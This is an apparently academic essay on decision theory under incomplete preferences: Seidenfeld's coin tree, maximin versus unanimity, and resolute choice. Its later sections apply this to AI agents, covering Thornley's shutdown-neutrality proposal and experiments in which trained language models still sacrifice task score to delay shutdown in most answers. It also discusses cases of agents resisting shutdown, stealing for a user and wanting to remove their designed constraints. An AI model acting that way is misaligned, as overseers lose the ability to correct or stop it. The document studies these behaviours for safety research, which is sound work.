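Incompleteness does not prevent this. An agent undecided between two maximin rankings has gaps in its preferences. But if both rankings favour the plan to take A when assessed before the toss, and both favour the 0.4 after tails, the agent still has to either abandon its plan or act against a strict preference. An expected utility maximizer has no gaps in its preferences and never faces that choice.

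### When the guarantee fails

The proof works only if F has a probability above zero. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, give an example with a single probability function. If an event occurs, the agent chooses between a bet worth 1.2 and a sure 1, and if it does not occur, the agent gets another bet worth 1.2. When the event has probability zero, both plans are worth 1.2, so the plan to take the sure 1 is undominated. But if the event does occur, the agent will prefer the bet.

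For an agent with a set of probability functions, this problem arises if even one function gives F probability zero, because the two plans then tie on that function. Bewley's axioms exclude such functions by requiring the agent to prefer any option that is better in one state of the world and no worse in the others. The agent can meet this requirement only if every function gives every state positive probability.

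The agent must also update every probability function in its set by Bayes's rule. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study markets in which people have Bewley preferences and learn new information over several dates. If these people don't update this way, their consumption decisions may be inconsistent over time. In the coin tree, for example, suppose that after tails the agent threw out every function on which E has a probability of 0.4 or more. It would then strictly prefer the sure 0.4 to A, so its plan to take A would go against its preferences.

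Finally, the better plan in the second step must be one the agent could have considered at the start. In an example from Bewley's paper, someone borrows now against an income that will be 3 in a bad state and 5 in a good one. The bad state has a probability between 1/6 and 1/3, and the utility of spending x is log(1 + x). If the borrower ignores the possibility of insurance, borrowing 2 is undominated.

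Now suppose an insurer offers one unit of income in the bad state in exchange for half a unit in the good state. Buying a little is better if the bad state has probability 1/3 and worse if it has probability 1/6, so the borrower may refuse. But however unlikely the offer was, it would have been better on every function to borrow slightly more at the start and insure the extra if an offer came. The borrower has therefore done worse than necessary, despite following an apparently undominated plan and never acting against a preference.

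### Seidenfeld's coin

In a 2002 paper contrasting maximin with E-admissibility, Seidenfeld built a tree to measure how much an agent loses by keeping to a plan. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and the probability of E is between 0.25 and 0.75. Contract D gives the holder bet A if the coin landed heads and bet B if it landed tails. Contract Dr gives the reverse. Before the agent learns how the coin landed, each contract is worth 0.5 under every probability function.

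The agent can take 0, buy D or Dr for 0.40, or first learn how the coin landed. If it learns the result, it can then take 0.05 or buy D or Dr for 0.35. Learning first therefore improves every later option by 0.05, but it also reduces each contract to a single bet. After heads, D is bet A and Dr is bet B, and each is worth between −0.10 and 0.40 after subtracting its price.

| Plan | Expected utility across the set |
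|---|---|
| Take 0 | 0 |
| Buy D or Dr at once | 0.10 |
| Learn, then take 0.05 either way | 0.05 |
| Learn, then buy D either way (or Dr either way) | 0.15 |
| Learn, then buy whichever contract gives A (or whichever gives B) | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| Learn, then buy a contract after one result and take 0.05 after the other | −0.025 to 0.225 |

The agents from the earlier trees behave as follows.

| Agent | What it does | Expected utility | Against a later strict preference? |
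|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated maximin | Buys D or Dr at once | 0.10 | no |
| Resolute maximin | Learns, then buys D | 0.15 | yes |
| Unanimity, keeps the 0.05 once it knows the result | Learns, then takes 0.05 | 0.05 | no |
| The same agent with foresight | Buys D or Dr at once | 0.10 | no |
| Unanimity, follows its plan | Learns, then buys D | 0.15 | no |
| E-admissibility, if it learns first | Buys D or Dr, never takes 0.05 | 0.15, or −0.10 to 0.40 if it always gets the same bet | no |

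Once a maximin agent knows the result, it prefers the sure 0.05 to a bet whose lowest value is −0.10. The sophisticated version foresees this and buys at once, giving up 0.05 to avoid learning how the coin landed. (Seidenfeld once writes this amount as 0.5, but the figures in the tree imply 0.05.) The agent would also refuse any larger reward for learning that was below 0.10.

The resolute version gets the full 0.15, but after heads it would prefer any sure amount above −0.10 to the bet it is about to buy. It would therefore pay almost 0.10 to be released from the plan. An agent that follows the unanimity rule would prefer to leave the plan only for a sure amount above 0.40, which is what the bet is worth if E has probability 0.75.

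The unanimity agent can still do badly. Keeping the 0.05 is incomparable with buying either contract, so its preferences allow it to keep the money after both heads and tails. Keeping it in both cases is worth 0.05 on every function, while buying D in both cases is worth 0.15. Even if the agent picked at random among the three options, learning would be worth about 0.117 on every function, still more than buying at once.

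To be sure of avoiding the dominated plan, the agent has to remember which plan it chose. Checking after the coin lands that some undominated plan would let it keep the 0.05 isn't enough. When the agent compares plans in pairs, the plan to buy A after heads and keep the 0.05 after tails is undominated, and so is the reverse plan. An agent that relied on the first plan after tails and the second after heads would keep the 0.05 whichever way the coin landed, which is the dominated plan.

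This loophole disappears if the agent can choose its plan by lottery, as Bewley's agents can. A 50-50 lottery between "always buy D" and "always buy whichever contract gives A" is better by 0.05, on every function, than buying A after one result and keeping the 0.05 after the other. Every plan that involves keeping the 0.05 is then dominated.

Levi's agent rejects the 0.05 without needing lotteries, because on every function in the agent's set, the better of the two bets is worth at least 0.15 after subtracting the price. This is enough for rejection because, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out, E-admissibility does not compare options in pairs.

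That protection disappears if only D is on sale after the agent learns the result. The sure 0.05 is then best after heads if E has a probability below 0.4, and best after tails if E has a probability above 0.6. It is therefore E-admissible in both cases, and Levi's second tier selects it because it is more secure. An agent that foresees this buys D at once for 0.40, just as the sophisticated maximin agent does. The proof about undominated plans covers only the first tier of Levi's theory. When security decides between E-admissible options, the agent's later preferences can again conflict with its plan.

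### Whether Levi's agent must learn first

Seidenfeld claims that learning first is the only E-admissible first move in the original tree. This is correct if the agent chooses among whole plans, because buying a contract immediately is always 0.05 worse than learning the result and then buying the same contract.

An agent that works backwards by predicting its own later purchase may reach a different answer. After the coin lands, both contracts are E-admissible, so the rule does not determine which one the agent will buy. Suppose it expects to buy whichever contract gives A. Learning is then worth the probability of E minus 0.35. On probability functions that give E a probability below 0.45, this is less than 0.10 and buying at once is better, so buying at once is E-admissible too.

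The claim seems to assume that, for each probability function, the agent will later make the purchase that is best according to that function. It would buy A if E has probability 0.75 and B if E has probability 0.25, and learning would be worth 0.40 in both cases. On that assumption, learning is worth at least 0.15 according to every function. But the agent doesn't know which function is right and will buy the same contract whatever the probability of E is.

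The exception is fairly narrow. If the agent expects to buy the same contract either way, or to pick one at random, learning is worth 0.15 on every function. Buying at once becomes E-admissible only if the agent expects to end up with the same bet at least 60% of the time.

*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* describes a way of working backwards that supports Seidenfeld's claim. At each later point, the agent keeps every acceptable continuation instead of predicting one choice, and it combines these continuations into plans. Here it keeps both contracts after heads and both after tails, which makes four plans. When the agent compares these plans with its other options at the start, all four remain E-admissible and buying at once does not. But an agent that uses this method and then picks one of the four is choosing a plan, not predicting its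 later purchase.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, a 2016 paper by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, is about a conflict between two attractive claims: that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence before making a decision, and that a rational agent may have a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele favour theories that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over ones that require it to.

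By this standard the unanimity rule does better than sophisticated maximin. A sophisticated maximin agent has to refuse to learn how the coin landed, because its ranking guarantees that it would take the 0.05 afterwards. The agent with incomplete preferences refuses only if it expects to keep the 0.05 more often than not, and its preferences don't make that expectation true.

This advantage may seem modest. The theory still counts an agent as rational when it gives up 0.05 to remain ignorant, and the agent's preferences require it to buy at once only when it is sure it would keep the 0.05. But the agent can remove the problem by changing a habit, while a maximin agent would have to change its preferences or learn to act against them.

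The coin is also unusual evidence, since it reveals nothing about E. *Normal form backward induction* gives a more ordinary example, in which someone going for a walk must decide whether to take a waterproof coat. Taking it is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it doesn't, while leaving it is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it doesn't. The walker puts 90% weight on a definite set of probabilities and allows any probabilities for the other 10%.

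Without a forecast, taking the waterproof and leaving it are incomparable. With a newspaper forecast, the walker would strictly prefer to take the waterproof if rain were predicted and to leave it otherwise. On every function in the set, buying the newspaper and following its forecast is better than going without if the newspaper costs less than 0.58. The limit would be 1.2 if the walker had no doubts about the definite probabilities. The gaps in the walker's preferences lower the price at which the forecast is clearly worth buying, but they do not make the walker want to avoid it.

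### Whether following the plan is resolute choice

The unanimity agent that gets 0.15 buys D after heads because that was its plan. If it had planned to buy Dr, it would now buy Dr, and if the tree had begun after heads, it could have taken the 0.05. A critic can say that this is just resolute choice, since Huntley and Troffaes call anyone "resolute" who adopts a whole plan and then follows it. If an agent with incomplete preferences may choose according to an earlier plan, it seems unfair to forbid a maximin agent to do the same.

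*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses "resolute" more narrowly, for an agent that carries out its plan even when this means choosing against its preferences at the time. Petersen's own rule never requires this. Rabinowicz makes a similar distinction in his account of tied options, where the agent keeps to a plan unless it has a positive reason to depart from it. After heads, only the maximin agent has such a reason, so the unanimity agent does not face Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute agent must either act against its preference or have changed it.

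On this reply, the plan only breaks a tie that the agent's preferences leave open. But this tie is harder to settle than indifference, because when an agent is indifferent, neither choice is a mistake on any probability function. Here, buying D after heads is worth 0.15 less than taking the sure amount if E has probability 0.25, and 0.35 more if E has probability 0.75. The agent follows its plan even though doing so is a mistake on some of the probability functions it takes seriously, but the proof guarantees that it will never be a mistake on all of them.

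A resolute maximin agent can reply, as Machina does, that it now prefers A to the 0.05 because tails would have given it B. But that preference depends on an outcome that can no longer happen, whereas the unanimity agent ranks its options the same way with or without the coin toss. The unanimity agent's history affects only which of the permitted options it takes.

How much this matters depends on how one thinks a past plan may influence a later choice. Someone who agrees with Elga about Sally, who is offered the same bet with and without an earlier refusal, will say that it may not influence the choice at all, and will reject both agents. Someone who fully accepts resolute choice thinks a plan may override what the agent would otherwise prefer, and so does not object to the maximin agent on this ground. The unanimity agent has an advantage only on the view in between, that a plan may settle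 what preferences leave open but may not override them. That view is plausible, because people often stick to an arbitrary choice without thinking it gives them a reason strong enough to outweigh a preference.

Bewley's theory shows that the intermediate view needs more than the preferences. His agent chooses an undominated plan at the start, which is enough to stop a money pump whose offers it foresaw. For unforeseen offers, he also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent changes its plan only if a new one is better on every function.

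Inertia protects the agent in Seidenfeld's tree only if the agent treats its plan as the starting point, as Bewley does. It then buys D. If it instead treats the 0.05 as what it already has and gives it up only for something it prefers, it keeps the 0.05 after either result and ends with the dominated plan. Bewley says that inertia does not follow from rationality and that choosing something incomparable with the starting point would be just as rational. So the agent's preferences allow it to follow its plan but give it no reason to.

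### What each side has to concede

Those who drop completeness have to accept that the agent's preferences alone do not make it safe. Two agents with the same set of probabilities can face the same coin and end up with 0.15 and 0.05, even though neither makes a choice that the unanimity rule forbids. They differ because one keeps to its plan, a habit the theory has to add. The agent must also remember its plan, and what it does after heads will depend on that memory. Anyone who insists on full separability will see this as at least a small fault.

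Anyone who proposes dropping independence has to say what the agent gives up in Seidenfeld's tree. If the agent respects separability and keeps its maximin ranking, it loses 0.05. If it sticks to the best plan, it either acts against its ranking of the remaining options or adopts a ranking that depends on how the coin might have landed. Before learning how the coin landed, a sophisticated maximin agent would give up almost 0.05 for a device that bound it to buy D afterwards. An agent that follows the unanimity rule and can rely on its own habits does not need the device.

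The sophisticated maximin agent gets its 0.10 without any such habits. It can predict its later choices from its own ranking, so it needs no memory of a plan and no rule for choosing between incomparable options. A defender of maximin can fairly say that 0.10 is better than the 0.05 that a careless agent with incomplete preferences may end up with. But that agent can become careful without changing its preferences, while the maximin agent can't reach 0.15 as long as it looks only at what can still happen and chooses what it then ranks highest.

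## What the comparison means for AI agents that act on unanimity

In Seidenfeld's tree with the contracts D and Dr, learning how the coin landed and then buying D is worth 0.15 whatever the probability of E. An agent with incomplete preferences can be sure of getting that value only if it keeps to its plan. The designer of an AI agent can try to make it keep to its plans. The designer also chooses the agent's decision rule, so the dispute over which axiom to give up becomes a practical question about which agent to build.

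### Three designs

A designer who wants unanimity can give the agent a default action, such as doing nothing or asking a person, which it abandons only if another action is better under every model it considers plausible. The designer can instead use a maximin agent, which may either reconsider at each step or, if it is resolute or updateless, follow the plan that looked best at the start.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a detailed maximin theory for AI. It addresses the problem that the world is too complicated for any agent's exact model of it to be right. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of probability functions, which can describe some features of the world and leave others open. The agent applies maximin to that set.

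When the agent learns something, it keeps a record, for each probability function, of the utility it had expected from the possibilities it can now rule out. Take the coin tree in which heads brings bet B and tails brings a choice between bet A and a sure 0.4. If E has probability p, the heads branch was worth 0.5 × (1 − p) to the agent at the start. After tails, it still counts that amount:

- A scores the lowest value of 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p, which is 0.5.
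- The sure 0.4 scores the lowest value of 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × 0.4, which is 0.325.

The agent takes A, as a resolute agent would, without needing to remember a plan. Infra-Bayesianism therefore combines maximin with updatelessness. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to agents that learn from rewards.

| | Unanimity with a default | Maximin, reconsidering at each step | Maximin, resolute or updateless |
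|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated plans | Avoids sure losses but may miss sure gains | May settle for less than the best plan | Follows the best plan it foresaw |
| Memory and foresight | Needs neither to avoid losses, but may need both to collect gains | Needs foresight | Needs foresight, and a record of its plan or of lost branches |
| Cost of inaction | High if the default is itself uncertain | Treats inaction like any other option | Treats inaction like any other option |
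| Unforeseen choices | Accepts only clear improvements | Treats each as a new problem | Has to work out what it would have planned |

If the default has the same value on every model, the unanimity agent and the maximin agent treat a single alternative the same way. Both give up a sure 0.2 for bet A, which is worth at least 0.25, and both refuse to give up a sure 0.4 for it. They differ when the default's value varies across models.

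Suppose an AI agent runs a reservoir. Leaving the gates alone is worth 1 if the week is dry and 0 if it is not, and the probability of a dry week is between 0.25 and 0.75. Opening the gates a little is worth 0.7 either way. The maximin agent opens them, because leaving them alone is worth only 0.25 under its most pessimistic model. The unanimity agent opens them only if that is better under every model, so it leaves them alone, because doing so is worth 0.75 under one of them. Adding models to make this agent more cautious can therefore only add to the cases where it does nothing. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) points out the further difficulty that some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

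The unanimity agent does better when it cannot foresee the decision tree. It accepts only changes that are improvements on all its models, so a series of surprise offers cannot leave it with something worse than it started with. A resolute agent has no plan for an offer it did not foresee. An updateless agent can ask what it would have planned, but the answer depends on what would have happened on branches that never occurred, which it may be unable to check. For example, the infra-Bayesian agent could be wrong about the coin, so that heads would have brought A instead of B. Taking A on tails would then complete a plan worth 0.25 in the worst case, while taking the sure 0.4 would complete one worth 0.325.

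A designer can also make maximin consistent over time without requiring the agent to follow a plan. Lim and Park propose standards for evaluating statistical decisions. These standards use a single probability distribution for the data and, for each possible result, the set of beliefs the researcher expects to hold after seeing it. The rule that looks best before the data arrive is then one the researcher will still want to follow afterward. As with Hill's rectangular sets, the drawback is that in the coin tree the agent would no longer take into account that A and B offset each other.

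Unanimity thus seems easiest to defend when the environment is unfamiliar and the default is known to be harmless. It is much harder to defend for a system like the reservoir, where doing nothing is also risky.

### What changes when someone designs the agent

One complaint about resolute choice is that people struggle to stick to a plan once their preferences favour something else. This complaint has less force against a machine whose designer can train it to follow plans. Thornley goes further and argues that it matters little whether resolute choice is rational. A designer who wants an agent that avoids money pumps only needs the agent to be able to make a plan and keep to it, and it clearly can.

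This leaves Gustafsson's complaint unanswered. A resolute maximin agent still either acts against its present ranking or has a ranking that depends on lost possibilities. The first case matters in practice to a designer, because an agent that can alter itself has a motive to remove the resoluteness its designer gave it. In Seidenfeld's tree, the agent would pay almost 0.10 to be free of its plan. The unanimity agent has no such motive if its plan was undominated and it updates in the standard way, because it never strictly prefers to depart from the plan.

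However, an agent that can alter itself may also be able to fill the gaps in its preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell argued that it would want to. An agent with foresight wouldn't get the gain they had in mind, but it still has no reason of its own to protect the gaps. Designers who want the gaps to last would have to protect them another way.

### Gaps that keep an agent from resisting shutdown

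Some researchers want those gaps because the gaps may make an agent safer. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, since it can usually achieve more that way. Thornley proposes to remove this reason by training agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they are shut down at the same time. Such an agent may prefer making five paperclips to making four before a given shutdown time, but it has no preference between any two futures with different shutdown times.

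These gaps are much wider than those of the agent with bets on E. A bonus of more than 0.5 would make that agent prefer A to B, but no improvement, however large, would make Thornley's agent prefer a long life to a short one.

In practice, an agent can rarely choose its shutdown time outright. Its actions only change the chances, as in Thornley's example of an agent that cares about paperclips:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
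|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each possible shutdown time. If one action is at least as good as another for every shutdown time, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality. Resisting uses up resources and leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent allows shutdown.

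Neutrality follows from the gaps together with a principle about ties and gaps, which Thornley illustrates with ice cream. Someone with no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel would not bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference between short and long lives would not give anything up to make a long one more likely.

Neutrality resembles the unanimity rule, with shutdown times in place of models. But an ordinary unanimity agent that cares about the total number of paperclips strictly prefers to resist shutdown if all its models agree on the figures in the table. Its preferences have gaps only where its models disagree, and a designer cannot count on them to disagree about whether to stay switched on.

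The argument has exceptions. Suppose the agent thinks that surviving after it resisted would show how powerful it is, and therefore expects ten paperclips if it resists and survives. Resisting is then worse if shutdown is early but better if it is late, so Neutrality does not determine the choice. Thornley thinks such cases are unlikely to cause much trouble, because surviving after putting very little into resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a feeble attempt that would almost certainly fail.

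### A complete ranking that violates independence

An agent that followed only Neutrality would often have no ranking of its options. It could not decide whether to give up $1 now for $3 later, because the investment is worse if shutdown comes first. Thornley therefore adds conditions that give the agent a utility for each shutdown time. It adds up these utilities and ignores how likely each time is. It then invests, since 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. (The first number in each sum is what it earns if shutdown comes early, and the second is what it earns if shutdown comes late.)

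Under these conditions, the agent can rank any two options that leave the same shutdown times possible. Thornley expects all its real choices to be of this kind, because a competent agent never treats a shutdown time as completely impossible. The agent can therefore rank any two options it faces in use, even though its preferences are incomplete in training.

They also violate independence, as a footnote in Thornley's paper shows with three lotteries:

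| Lottery | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% chance, worth 1 | 20% chance, worth 6 |
| Y | 20% chance, worth 1 | 80% chance, worth 5 |
| Z | does not happen | certain, worth 1 |

The agent prefers X to Y because they are equal if shutdown is early and X is better if it is late. When each is mixed with an even chance of Z, the average values given late shutdown are 1.83 for the mixture with X and 2.78 for the mixture with Y. Y's mixture is worth more because most of Y's probability is on late shutdown, so Z dilutes it less. The agent now prefers the mixture with Y. Even the weakest version of independence that Gustafsson defends rules out this outright reversal.

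The best-known plan for using incomplete preferences in AI thus produces an agent that, once in use, gives up independence instead of completeness. It has the same problem over time as the maximin agent, a problem Thornley calls "managing the news". Suppose the agent has earned 2 and is waiting for a coin toss. On heads, it will earn nothing more and shutdown will be late. On tails, there is an 80% chance of early shutdown and a 20% chance that it survives to earn 3 more. By resisting shutdown on tails, it could swap those two probabilities.

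Before the toss, planning to resist on tails raises the average result of a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.33, because the good tails outcome then makes up more of the cases where shutdown is late. If the agent gives both shutdown times equal weight, it prefers this plan as long as resisting makes each tails outcome worse by less than about 0.58. But once the coin has landed tails, resisting only makes the outcome worse at each shutdown time, so the agent prefers to allow shutdown.

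Here it is safer for the agent to abandon its plan, because a fully resolute agent would carry it out and resist. Thornley relies on agents being unable to bind themselves easily in such cases, for instance by building a robot in advance to resist for them. Yet in the same paper, Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect incomplete preferences from money pumps. These positions are consistent only if the agent uses plans to settle choices that its preferences leave open and never to override a preference. A designer who trained an agent to follow every plan it made could undo the safety that incomplete preferences were meant to provide.

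Thornley accepts that money pumps against independence might give the agent a reason to change its preferences, but argues that such changes would be difficult and take resources. A neutral agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, so people would probably notice the changes.

### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent making money for its user can either earn $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of surviving to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 1% chance. For any given shutdown time, stealing earns $1 more, so the agent steals, even though this lowers the user's expected gain from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, because it will not resist.

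In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers such losses too high a "safety tax". In one example, an agent can press a button to prolong its task and collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, however many coins are at stake. The button gives the agent direct control over its shutdown time, which Thornley does not expect agents to have in real use. But Thorstad's criticism does not depend on such control, because the stealing example shows a similar loss without it.

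Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters. Thorstad argues that there is only weak evidence that they would. In the most thorough experiment Thorstad discusses, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, and none of the tasks involved serious harm. Designers may still want a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent understanding its instructions.

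### Training agents to be neutral

The training method rewards an agent for varying the length of its trajectories. The agent goes through the same task many times without being able to remember which lengths it chose before. In each round, its reward is

(its score ÷ the best possible score for the length it chose) × λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often it has already chosen that length, i is the number of the round and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third, choosing short again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing long multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, the best it can do is to choose each length at random with equal probability and then get the highest score it can.

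Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this with very simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks that collect coins on small grids, where a button delays shutdown. They trained the networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a language model, but later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the language-model results. They reran those experiments with larger models and random option order, and published the new results in October 2026.

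This update, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports neutrality scores of about 0.75 and 0.77 for coin-collecting agents trained with two algorithms. A score of 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time, and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected more of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for agents with the ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing randomly kept them from memorizing the training grids.

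The four language models trained on 2,048 written tasks, such as analysing a dataset for an economist. In most of them, the model chose between an early and a late shutdown and between stronger and weaker work. The main test was whether this training would carry over to a kind of choice the models had not seen. In one example, a model writing a case brief has a 65% chance of early shutdown. The brief will score 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes its expected score writes the script, while a neutral one does not.

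| Model | Neutrality score, ordinary and new training | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary and new | The same when the gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

The new training made all four models less willing to give something up to delay shutdown. When the gain was small, two of the models did so in less than 50% of answers, which added randomness alone could not have caused. The models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the score for at least one shutdown time and lowered it for neither.

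But on the main test, every model still made a sacrifice to delay shutdown in about two thirds of its answers or more. The models had learned to choose at random between short and long tasks, but had not reliably learned the neutrality that is supposed to follow. Either they did not meet some of the other conditions in Thornley's argument, or the training did not carry over fully to choices involving chance. The tests were also written multiple-choice questions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a more realistic test, which inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents working on tasks such as programming.

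### Hard choices and human preferences

Incomplete preferences may also matter because the people an AI agent serves have them. Companies often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that this method doesn't let people say they cannot compare the answers. Someone forced to choose may choose differently the next time, and so look irrational to the system that learns from those choices. They prove that a machine has less reason to defer to a person it considers irrational, unless it accounts for its uncertainty about what that person wants. Treating incomplete preferences as irrational could therefore make the machine less likely to accept correction.

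For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead of completeness. Their agent ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above every other goal, so no amount of success at its task can outweigh disobedience. This avoids the recklessness of a neutral agent but requires the agent to learn correctly what counts as disobeying. Thornley wants to avoid relying on such learning, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences, whereas the length of a trajectory is easy to observe.

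Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot recognize incomparable options because their designers build them as optimizers. Many agents give each goal a fixed weight and add up the results to produce a complete ranking. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all goals. Wang objects that such a list can contain options of very unequal importance, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and that it does not show whether two options are equal or incomparable.

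An agent that applies the unanimity rule to a set of reasonable weightings could avoid both problems. No reasonable weighting would favour the cake, so the agent would not have to treat the two options as incomparable. It could also distinguish equal options, which tie on every weighting, from incomparable ones, which are ranked differently by different weightings. Someone would still have to decide which weightings are reasonable.

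Wang's other problem is harder for such an agent. People sometimes resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option. An AI agent could do this only if it could change its own goals, and Wang thinks giving it that freedom involves trade-offs that are difficult to assess. The case against that freedom is clearer for Thornley's proposal, because an agent that deliberated until it preferred longer lives would lose the preferential gap that keeps it from resisting shutdown.

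### What tests of language models can show

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not. The paper also examines one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it chose between a sure amount and a gamble with known chances, it almost always took whichever had the higher expected value. Such a model satisfies independence for gambles of this kind.

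The model behaved differently when it did not know the chances. Offered a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, it strongly preferred the known bet. This alone does not violate independence, because the model might think the unknown chance is below 50%. To rule that out, a test would have to switch which outcome wins the unknown bet. If the model still strictly preferred the known bet, no single probability could explain both choices.

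Even that result would not show which rule the model follows. A maximin agent strictly prefers the known bet both times. A unanimity agent finds the two bets incomparable, but would make the same choices if it had a habit of taking the safer option. Adding a small bonus to the unknown bet would not distinguish the two agents, since both would keep choosing the known bet.

Similarly, a test that always requires an answer does not by itself show whether a model's preferences are complete. A model that gives the same answer every time may have a preference, or it may be unable to compare the options and follow a fixed rule, such as taking the first one listed. A model whose answers vary may be indifferent, unable to compare the options, or applying a complete ranking unreliably. *Towards shutdownable agents* defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, which is convenient for training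 but does not distinguish these cases.

Suppose a model chooses A over B in half its answers. Repeating the question with gradually larger bonuses on A would help show why. If the model is indifferent, even a tiny bonus should make it choose A every time. If it has a complete ranking that it applies unreliably, its share of A answers should rise steadily as the bonus grows. If it has a gap and picks at random within it, the share should stay near one half until the bonus is large enough to close the gap. The test would also have to vary the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first one listed would otherwise seem to have a firm preference.
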